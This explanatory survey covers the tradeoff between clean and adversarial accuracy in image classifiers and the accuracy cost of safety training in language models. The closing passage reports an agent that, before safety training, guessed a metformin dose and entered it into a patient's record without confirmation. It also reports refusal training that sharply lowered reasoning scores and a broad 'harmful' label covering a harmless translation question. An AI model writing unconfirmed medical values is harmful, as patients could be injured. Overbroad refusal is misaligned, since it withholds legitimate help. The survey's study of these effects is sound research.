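Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. It has two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, which are of two kinds.

- One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. If $p=0.95$, it points to the correct class 95% of the time.
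- Many weak features each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other, where $\eta$ is a small number.

If $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them cancels most of the random variation. The average then has a mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone gives only 95% accuracy, so ordinary training favours the weak ones.

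Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. This is far too little to turn the strong feature from 1 into −1, but it is enough to move the centre of every weak feature's curve from $0.03$ to $-0.03$. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of a genuine input from the other class.

The bound follows from inputs whose strong and weak features point to different classes.

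1. Among unaltered inputs, this happens when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. The classifier should then trust the weak features.
2. Among attacked inputs, it happens when the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier should then trust the strong feature.
3. The classifier cannot tell these two situations apart, so it has to treat them alike.
4. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of unaltered inputs. Even if all its mistakes fall within the 5% from step 1, it trusts the strong feature in only a fifth of such cases.
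5. Under attack, it is therefore right in at most a fifth of the 95% from step 2, which is 19% of all inputs.

The classifier could also gain some robust accuracy by contradicting both kinds of feature when they agree, but this would cost much more clean accuracy for each point gained. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-d$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,d$$

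For $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19, which gives these limits.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The limits apply to every classifier, however large, and more training data cannot raise them. But the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is small, at most five points, because a classifier can always get 95% on both clean and robust accuracy by relying on the strong feature alone. Going from 99% to 95% clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy by 76 points, so the trade breaks even when only 5% of inputs are attacked.

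If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time, the unavoidable loss would be at most a tenth of a percentage point. A reviewer therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether a loss of eight points on CIFAR-10 was necessary. To decide that, the reviewer would need to know how well the features an attacker cannot change predict the labels of real photographs.

Tsipras and colleagues also measured the accuracy loss on real images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 92.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% when the attacker could change colour values by 2 steps out of 255, to 86.5% with 4 steps and to 79.6% with 8. On MNIST, an easier benchmark of handwritten digits, training against a weak attack did not lower accuracy, and training against one three times as strong lowered it by about two points. These results are compatible with both the theorem and the rival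 explanations.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an even simpler example of an unavoidable conflict. The inputs are points on a line divided into stripes that alternate between two classes. Each stripe is only as wide as the attacker's reach, so the attacker can move any point into a stripe of the other class. A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly scores 0% under attack, while one that always gives the same answer scores 50% with or without an attack.

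They also proposed TRADES, one of the most widely used alternatives to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already get the unaltered image wrong, or it may get it right but change its answer when the attacker alters the image. TRADES penalises the two failures separately:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\;\Bigl(L\bigl(f(x),\,y\bigr)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\,\in\,S}\,L\bigl(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

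Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for adversarial training. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second measures how far the attacker can move the network's output from its output for the unaltered image, whether or not the original output was correct.

The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, controls how much the second part matters. With $\beta=0$ the formula describes ordinary training. A very large $\beta$ favours a network that gives the same answer for every image, like the classifier that always answers "ship". The table shows results between these extremes for a small network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the break-even attack rate for moving to each row from the previous one.

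| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 14% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 27% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 34% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 59% |

The first gains in robustness lower clean accuracy less than the last ones do. On MNIST, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, probably because the task is easier. These figures come from one method, one network and one set of training images. A better method might reach the same robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

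### Are the classes too close together?

In the striped example, an attacker can turn an input of one class into a genuine input of the other. In their NeurIPS paper *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this could happen in four standard image sets. For each training image, they found the closest training image from a different class. They measured distance as the largest difference in any colour value of any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also the usual measure of an attack's size.

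| Image set | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. Distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger. In every dataset, the classes are separated by more than twice the attack size.

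Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this well separated. Their classifier assigns each image to the class containing the image closest to it. Suppose the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an image by less than $r$. The altered image is then less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

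But the proof uses every image that could belong to a class, not just those in the training set. A real classifier has to label new photographs. The measurements show that a new picture of a cat is unlikely to be almost identical to a training picture of a dog, but they don't show that it will be closer to a training picture of a cat than to one of a dog.

The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described can occur even when a dataset passes the distance test. Suppose someone drew 50,000 inputs from their invented task, which has 10,000 weak features. With so many features, two inputs from different classes would almost certainly differ by at least 4 in one of them. That is more than sixty times the attack size of 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the test. A classifier could memorise the sample and be robust on it, but the theorem would still limit its accuracy on new inputs.

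Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cannot guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on all possible images. They still conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification, but the distances they measured are not enough to establish this.

Human vision is better evidence that robust classifiers exist. People usually can't see the attacker's changes, so they recognise an altered photograph as easily as the original. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use non-robust features, which are patterns an attacker can manipulate. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust at human accuracy, but not that a robust classifier can be as accurate as the best ordinary network.

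### Robust networks do poorly on new images

Yang and colleagues also compared how networks performed on their CIFAR-10 training images and on new ones.

| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, new images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

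The robust networks were both accurate and robust on their training images, but they generalised poorly to new ones. Clean accuracy was lower on new images than on training images by about 16 points for the adversarially trained network and 6 for the ordinary one. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 points lower on new images than on training images.

The researchers tried to narrow these gaps with dropout. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network with $\beta=3$ from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The best ordinary network had 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout removed almost half of the loss in clean accuracy. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10. With dropout, the TRADES network in the table above reached 84.69% clean and 52.32% robust accuracy, but was still about nine points less accurate on unaltered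 images than an ordinary network.

A more recent study, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a minority of hard images causes much of the problem. Attacks during training made these images much harder to learn but barely affected easy ones. Late in training, the network started to fit the hard images, apparently by memorising their labels, and its robust accuracy on new images fell quickly. Removing hard images from training improved accuracy, more so for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The researchers therefore proposed a milder remedy that keeps the hard images but gives the network less certain labels for them.

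### Too little data

Adversarial training can make a network less accurate even though the examples it adds are all correctly labeled. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists.

They studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. When several sets of weights fit the training data, their training rule chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose there are three features, and the correct weights for the first two are 1 and 0.

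1. The only training example has the features (0, 0, 1). It reveals the third weight but nothing about the first two, so the rule sets those to 0 and 0.
2. Someone adds a second, correctly labelled example with the features (1, 1, 0). Its value is 1, so the first two weights must now add up to 1.
3. The smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second has moved away from its correct value of 0.

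If the second feature usually takes larger values than the first, the error in its weight affects the predictions more. For example, if its average square is ten times as large and the two features vary independently around zero, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75 (in units of the first feature's average square). Correct information makes the predictions worse here because the training rule spreads the weight evenly when it should not. The problem disappears when there are enough varied examples to determine all the weights.

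Image classifiers are far more complicated than this, but Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks shrank as they used more labelled images, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited data.

Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the opposite, most clearly on MNIST. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images and reduced it when they had many. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which, for small attacks, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then disappears. But for attacks strong enough to change an input's true class, a gap remains even with unlimited data.

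Labelled photographs are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training, which can learn from unlabelled ones.

1. They train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. This network labels a large collection of additional images, inevitably making some mistakes.
3. They train a second network on all the images, both unaltered and attacked.

The second network learns to match the predictions of the accurate ordinary network on many more images than the original training set contains. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression on data without random errors, a version of this method gives the best possible robustness without losing ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images cut the accuracy loss from 7.9 to 3.4 points. They leave open whether enough unlabelled images would eliminate it.

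More data is not guaranteed to help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists, and for which a simple algorithm can learn a classifier with perfect clean accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across these tasks. One fragile feature always identifies the label. The robust features also determine the label, but a learner cannot work out the rule from the training examples. The theorem does not show that photographs are like this, but it does show that proving a robust classifier exists, as Yang and colleagues did, does not prove that anyone can train one.

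### Models that are too simple

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to be robust, and suggests that the models researchers train may be too simple to match them.

His first example resembles the task of Tsipras and colleagues without its strong feature. Every feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time, and the attacker can change each one by up to 0.5. With 40,000 features, a classifier that adds them up is almost always right on unaltered inputs. The sum is typically about 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 200, but the attacker can shift it by 20,000.

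A slightly more complicated classifier can undo the attack by rounding each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before adding. It is then as accurate on attacked inputs as on unaltered ones. Nakkiran proved that classifiers that only weight and add the features cannot do this, and that among a simple group of them, higher accuracy on unaltered inputs comes with lower robustness.

Rounding works because a value such as 0.5 never occurs naturally, so it reveals the tampering. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the weak features can take any value, so an attacked input looks genuine and rounding cannot restore the original.

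Nakkiran's second example is harder to fix because a robust classifier can't rely on the easy but fragile feature that reveals the label. It has to calculate the label from the other features, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of those features. He says such an extreme case is unlikely to occur in nature, but a milder version might.

Some evidence from image classification supports this explanation, since Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks cope better with adversarial training. But Raghunathan and colleagues point out that modern networks are large enough to memorise even random labels. Yang and colleagues' robust networks also classified more than 90% of their attacked training images correctly, so they were large enough to fit those images. A larger network might still learn a rule that works better on new images.

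### How far the best boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* a limit on how much geometric accuracy the most robust classifier can lose in two-class tasks, if the model can be as complicated as necessary. A classifier divides the possible inputs into two regions, one for each class. Geometric accuracy compares the most robust classifier's regions with those of the most accurate ordinary classifier, based on the largest distance from a point in one classifier's region to the other's corresponding region.

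If the attacker can move inputs by up to $\varepsilon$, this distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ when the ordinary classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the boundary may have corners. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore halves the limit for a smooth boundary and lowers it by about 29% for one that may have corners. The theorem assumes that the data vary smoothly and that one class steadily becomes more likely than the other across the boundary.

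This is encouraging for small attacks, but geometric accuracy differs from the share of images a model labels correctly. If many images lie near the boundary, a small shift can cause many mistakes. The constant also depends on the data and can grow with the number of features, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features.

The number of training examples is a bigger obstacle. Morris and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for limited data, but it requires at least roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{1.5\,m}$ examples for inputs with $m$ features. For CIFAR-10 and the usual attack size, that number has nearly 7,000 digits. Real networks learn from far fewer images, so the theorem cannot explain how well they perform.

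The bound of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues, contrasting it with their own result, describe it as applying to linear classifiers, which weight and add features. The two theorems are still compatible, because the strong feature takes only two values and so violates the smoothness assumption.

### Do the theorems contradict one another?

They do not, because each describes a different kind of task.

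| Source | Main assumption | Can a classifier be fully accurate and robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Attacked weak features look genuine, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (striped example) | The attacker can always reach the other class | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes are at least twice the attack size apart | Yes |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | A perfect solution exists, but data are limited | Yes, given enough data |
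| Nakkiran | A robust solution exists, but simple models cannot express it | Yes, with a more complicated model |
| Morris and colleagues | The model can take any form, and the data vary smoothly | The best boundary moves only slightly for small attacks |

The disagreement is about which assumptions fit photographs. People can still see the correct class in most CIFAR-10 images after an attack, so the striped example describes them poorly. A few images may be so blurred or ambiguous that a small change removes the information needed to classify them, and some loss on those would be unavoidable. For the rest, the large gap in accuracy between training images and new ones points to limited data and imperfect training methods as the cause. If so, the loss should shrink when researchers use more images, and it has.

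### How far the loss has shrunk

The table shows some CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench, whose newest results are from 2024. All the networks are WideResNets, a standard design. The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic version. DKL is a 2024 method named after its loss function, decoupled Kullback–Leibler divergence. Synthetic images are training images generated by another model.

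| Model | Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| DKL | 34-10 | none | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| DKL | 28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Top model | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Of the two DKL entries, the one trained with 20 million extra images had almost seven points more clean accuracy and over ten points more robust accuracy, even though its network was slightly smaller. Real photographs have a similar effect. Adding them to a 2020 defence, with the same 70-16 network, raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. If the tradeoff were entirely a property of the images, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the earlier networks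 must still have been far from the limit for both scores to rise this much together.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so 20 million is 400 times as many and 300 million is 6,000 times as many. The leaderboard does not list how much compute each model used, but the top model is also wider than the ordinary network in the table and more than three times as deep. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, and researchers also have to train the model that generates the images.

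Two entries have higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network. One of them, MixedNUTS, combines several networks and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Robustness may still lower clean accuracy, because the best result Bunzel cites for an ordinary network is 99.5%, and more images or a larger design would probably help an ordinary network too.

Progress without extra images has been much slower. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack at a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the attack on these fragile images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, whereas weakening it on other images made the network much less robust. The paper's method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on the fragile images. It also trains the network to respond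 consistently to mixtures of altered images.

On a 28-10 network, RAAT reached 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for ordinary adversarial training in the same study. On a smaller network, a version of RAAT built on ReBAT reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy. It beat RPAT, the 2025 method of Wang and Liu, by about half a point on clean accuracy and one point on robust accuracy. RAAT improved both scores, but its 28-10 network is still about seven points less accurate on clean images than the RobustBench network trained without adversarial examples. The original network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points.

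Other recent work tries to reduce the computing resources needed for robustness. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start with a network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They use a short trial run to find the roughly 5% of parameters that adversarial training changes most, then train only those. On one of their networks, this gave better robustness than training every parameter, and all their experiments ran on a single graphics card. The method saves memory but not calculation, because it still computes adjustments for every parameter at each step. It also relies on ImageNet's additional photographs, and Wang, Ding and Wang still describe the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy as persistent.

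A reviewer should therefore compare a new defence with others that used a similar network and similar amounts of data. A loss of seven points is normal for a 28-10 network trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but poor for one also trained on 20 million synthetic images. Demanding no loss would rule out nearly every defence so far and favour the few laboratories that can afford hundreds of millions of extra images.

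## Does safety training lower language models' scores?

Safety training often lowers language models' scores, but the loss depends heavily on the model and the training method. Measured losses range from zero to almost 40 points. Some of the lost points come from refusals or other changes in how the model responds, so it may still be able to solve the problems it now gets wrong.

### Early measurements

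*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested simple ways of making language models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as giving them suitable instructions. The benefits grew with model size, and large models performed as well as before.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some general ability after reinforcement learning from human feedback, while larger ones gained some, according to a passage quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay. The larger models could also learn specialized skills such as programming without becoming less aligned.

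In the same year, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's training on human feedback reversed much of its drop in scores on public benchmarks. The model kept training on next-word prediction, using the kind of text it had first learned from, while it learned from the feedback.

### Averaging the old and new models

Pretraining data is only one possible remedy. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. The model then wrote several responses to each request, and they trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. They repeated this many times and tested the model on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

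As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation fell steadily. Common sense scores rose at first and then fell, so someone who stopped training early could have reported a gain.

The remedies included stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalising answers that differed from the old model's. All of them reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best tradeoff curve came from one of the simplest methods, which averages the parameters of the model before and after training:

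$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

If a parameter was 0.2 before training and 0.6 afterwards, $\alpha=0.5$ sets it to 0.4. Changing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moves the model from its old behaviour to its new one without further training.

Averaging also beat adding pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers used up to four times as much pretraining data as new training data. That was only about 0.01% of the data used in pretraining, which may be too little to preserve everything the model had learned. Ouyang and colleagues' remedy may therefore work better for developers who can use more pretraining data.

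Lin and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why averaging works. The old and new models partly rely on different features of the text, each of which sometimes fails. An averaged model can use both sets, which helps most where the two tasks need similar features. The tasks are more likely to do so in a network's early layers, which represent basic properties of words. When the researchers averaged only those layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They then chose a separate $\alpha$ for each block of layers, which improved the curve further.

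Averaging takes almost no compute, so it is a good baseline for papers that propose a new way to reduce the alignment tax. A method that beats only plain safety training may still be worse than averaging.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, have lost much more accuracy in some experiments. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen model on worked solutions to hard problems. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same short thinking followed by a refusal, while SafeChain has long, varied reasoning before the answer.

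The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
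| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

About ten minutes of safety training with DirectRefusal on eight graphics cards almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points, more than the model had gained from its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions.

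The averages are rough because AIME has only 30 questions, so the ten-point fall on AIME after SafeChain training is only three more wrong answers. If every question counted equally, the loss would be about five points for SafeChain and 37 for DirectRefusal. "Harmful" is also a broad category. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which a language student might ask.

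They repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter models made from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points on both. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only one point on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO, it lowered accuracy from 49.49% to 41.41%, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO was better on both measures without SafeChain, so reviewers can't assume that a method that lowers accuracy also makes a model safer.

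These models have more than three times as many parameters as the threshold in Bai and colleagues' experiments, so size alone doesn't protect a model from lower scores. But Huang and colleagues used a simplified procedure, training the models on reasoning first and then only on safety examples. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model inspired the procedure, tried to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the last stage of R1's training. Models that keep practising reasoning during safety training may lose much less accuracy.

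The table also shows that reasoning training reduced safety, raising the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Thinking itself may contribute to this rise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models whose thinking users can switch on and off without changing any parameters. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the rise for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, could have been due to chance.

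### Training examples in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written its examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a method on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*.

1. They take a safety example whose reasoning and answer came from another model or a person.
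2. The model that will undergo safety training rewrites both in its own words.
3. A filter rejects rewrites that run on too long or comment on the instructions, and restores the original text in those cases.
4. The model trains on the resulting examples.

They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of s1.1-32B, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

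| Safety dataset | Accuracy with original examples | Accuracy with rewritten examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain on DirectRefusal as 30.2%, but it is 30.2 percentage points. The model was still nine points less accurate than before safety training. The rewritten examples also slightly reduced its average rate of safe responses, from 99.5% to 96.3%. Average safety hardly changed on the other two datasets.

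On s1.1-32B, safety training with the original DirectRefusal examples lowered average accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%. Rewriting the examples raised accuracy to 60.1%, but safe responses to one set of disguised harmful requests fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

Xie and colleagues argue that unfamiliar writing causes the damage by changing how the model usually reasons. To test this, they measured how closely a model's answers to mathematics problems resembled those it gave before safety training. Training on more of the original examples made the answers less similar and less accurate. Replacing more of the examples in a set of 600 with rewritten ones made the answers more similar and raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

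This fits their explanation, but rewriting changes more than the style. DirectRefusal repeats one piece of thinking in all its examples, and R1-ACT uses a fixed three-step structure. Rewriting probably makes both more varied, so the model may no longer learn to begin every answer in the same way. STAR-1's reasoning was already more varied, and it gained least from rewriting, as one would expect if repetition were the main problem. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a different model rewrite the examples, which would add variety without making them sound like the model in training.

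The training method may matter as much as the examples. When Xie and colleagues used the rewritten DirectRefusal examples to train only a small set of added parameters, average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original 57.8%, and 98.7% of responses were safe. The corresponding run with the original examples is hard to interpret. Its scores on three safety benchmarks are identical to the untrained model's, so the training may not have changed the model at all.

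### Removing the conflict during training

In their survey of papers up to June 2025, Wang and colleagues found that remedies for the safety tax still left a slight loss of reasoning ability. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove it by changing the training steps themselves. They define the tax as

$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_{\text{before}}) - J(\theta_{\text{after}})\bigr)$$

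where $J$ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks. If the score falls from 65 to 60, the tax is 5. If it rises, the tax is zero, so the definition does not allow a negative tax.

Their method works out two directions at each step of training. Moving the parameters in direction $s$ would improve safety fastest, and moving them in direction $r$ would improve reasoning fastest. If the two partly oppose each other, the program removes the conflicting part of $s$:

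$$s' = s - \frac{\min(0,\; s\cdot r)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r$$

Suppose there are only two parameters, with $r=(1, 0)$ and $s=(-1, 2)$. The safety step $s$ would undo some reasoning by lowering the first parameter. The formula changes $s$ to $s'=(0, 2)$, which leaves the first parameter alone and keeps the helpful change to the second. The program then takes a step that combines $s'$ with $r$.

Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the adjusted safety steps do not harm reasoning. Small errors can still add up over many steps, and the proof covers only the kinds of reasoning included in training.

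They tested the method on three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, using two mathematics benchmarks, two programming benchmarks and a test of general knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Average before | Average after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94% | 47.39% | 0 |
| 7 billion | 65.50% | 64.82% | 0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35% | 73.84% | 0 |

Some individual test scores fell more than the averages did. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, and small gains on three of the other tests offset less than half of that loss. For someone who wanted a programming assistant, that drop would matter more than the average. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about three points on general knowledge.

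The method also trains the models on mathematics and programming problems, which could raise their scores and hide damage from the safety examples. The clearest evidence for the adjusted steps therefore comes from comparing models trained with and without the adjustment when both received this extra training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the adjustment raised the MATH-500 score from 90.60% to 93.06% and the LiveCodeBench score from 32.53% to 33.73%, but most of the programming loss remained.

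Sun and colleagues also tested STAR-1, which lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's average by about four points. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the same dataset lowered s1.1-7B's score by about 17 points. The two groups used different models and benchmarks, so reviewers can't assume that a safety dataset will always lower scores by the same amount.

### The same training on two models

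In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) directly compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B by training both on the same conversations and then on the same preference data, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Their method lets users adjust the strength of this second stage afterwards.

At each word, the system calculates one set of scores for the possible next words with the preference training and another set without it. It combines them as

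$$\lambda \times \text{scores with preference training} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{scores without it}$$

With $\lambda=0$ the preference training has no effect, and with $\lambda=1$ it has its normal effect. Setting $\lambda=2$ doubles the effect, so a word that scores 3 without the training and 5 with it gets a score of 7.

The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions.

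| Strength ($\lambda$) | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 56.37 | 57.01 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 57.26 | 60.05 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 58.44 | 60.65 | 56.90 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 59.59 | 57.92 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 61.07 |

At normal strength, Qwen lost 9.5 points on mathematics and gained about two on truthfulness, while Llama gained on both. A paper that tested only one of these models at this strength could therefore have reported either a large loss or none, depending on the model. Qwen began with a much higher mathematics score and so had more to lose, but these results do not show whether this explains the difference.

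The loss was also concentrated in mathematics. Even at double strength, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 71.39 to 69.31, and Llama's stayed at about 60. A reviewer who sees only a general knowledge score could miss most of the loss.

Increasing the strength did not always improve the model's answers either. On Arena-Hard, where another model compares answers to difficult requests, Qwen's win rate rose from 8.3% without preference training to 45.1% at normal strength and 50.8% at $\lambda=1.5$. At $\lambda=2$ the win rate was 50.3%, and the mathematics score had fallen by another 3.5 points. Someone who mainly wanted answers that people prefer would have no reason to go beyond 1.5.

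### Agents that act too soon

Acting safely can mean that an AI agent leaves a task unfinished. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which agents use simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose.

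Before safety training, a Qwen agent guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in a patient's record. A second model, scoring from 0 to 3, gave it 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After the training, the agent asked the user to confirm the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

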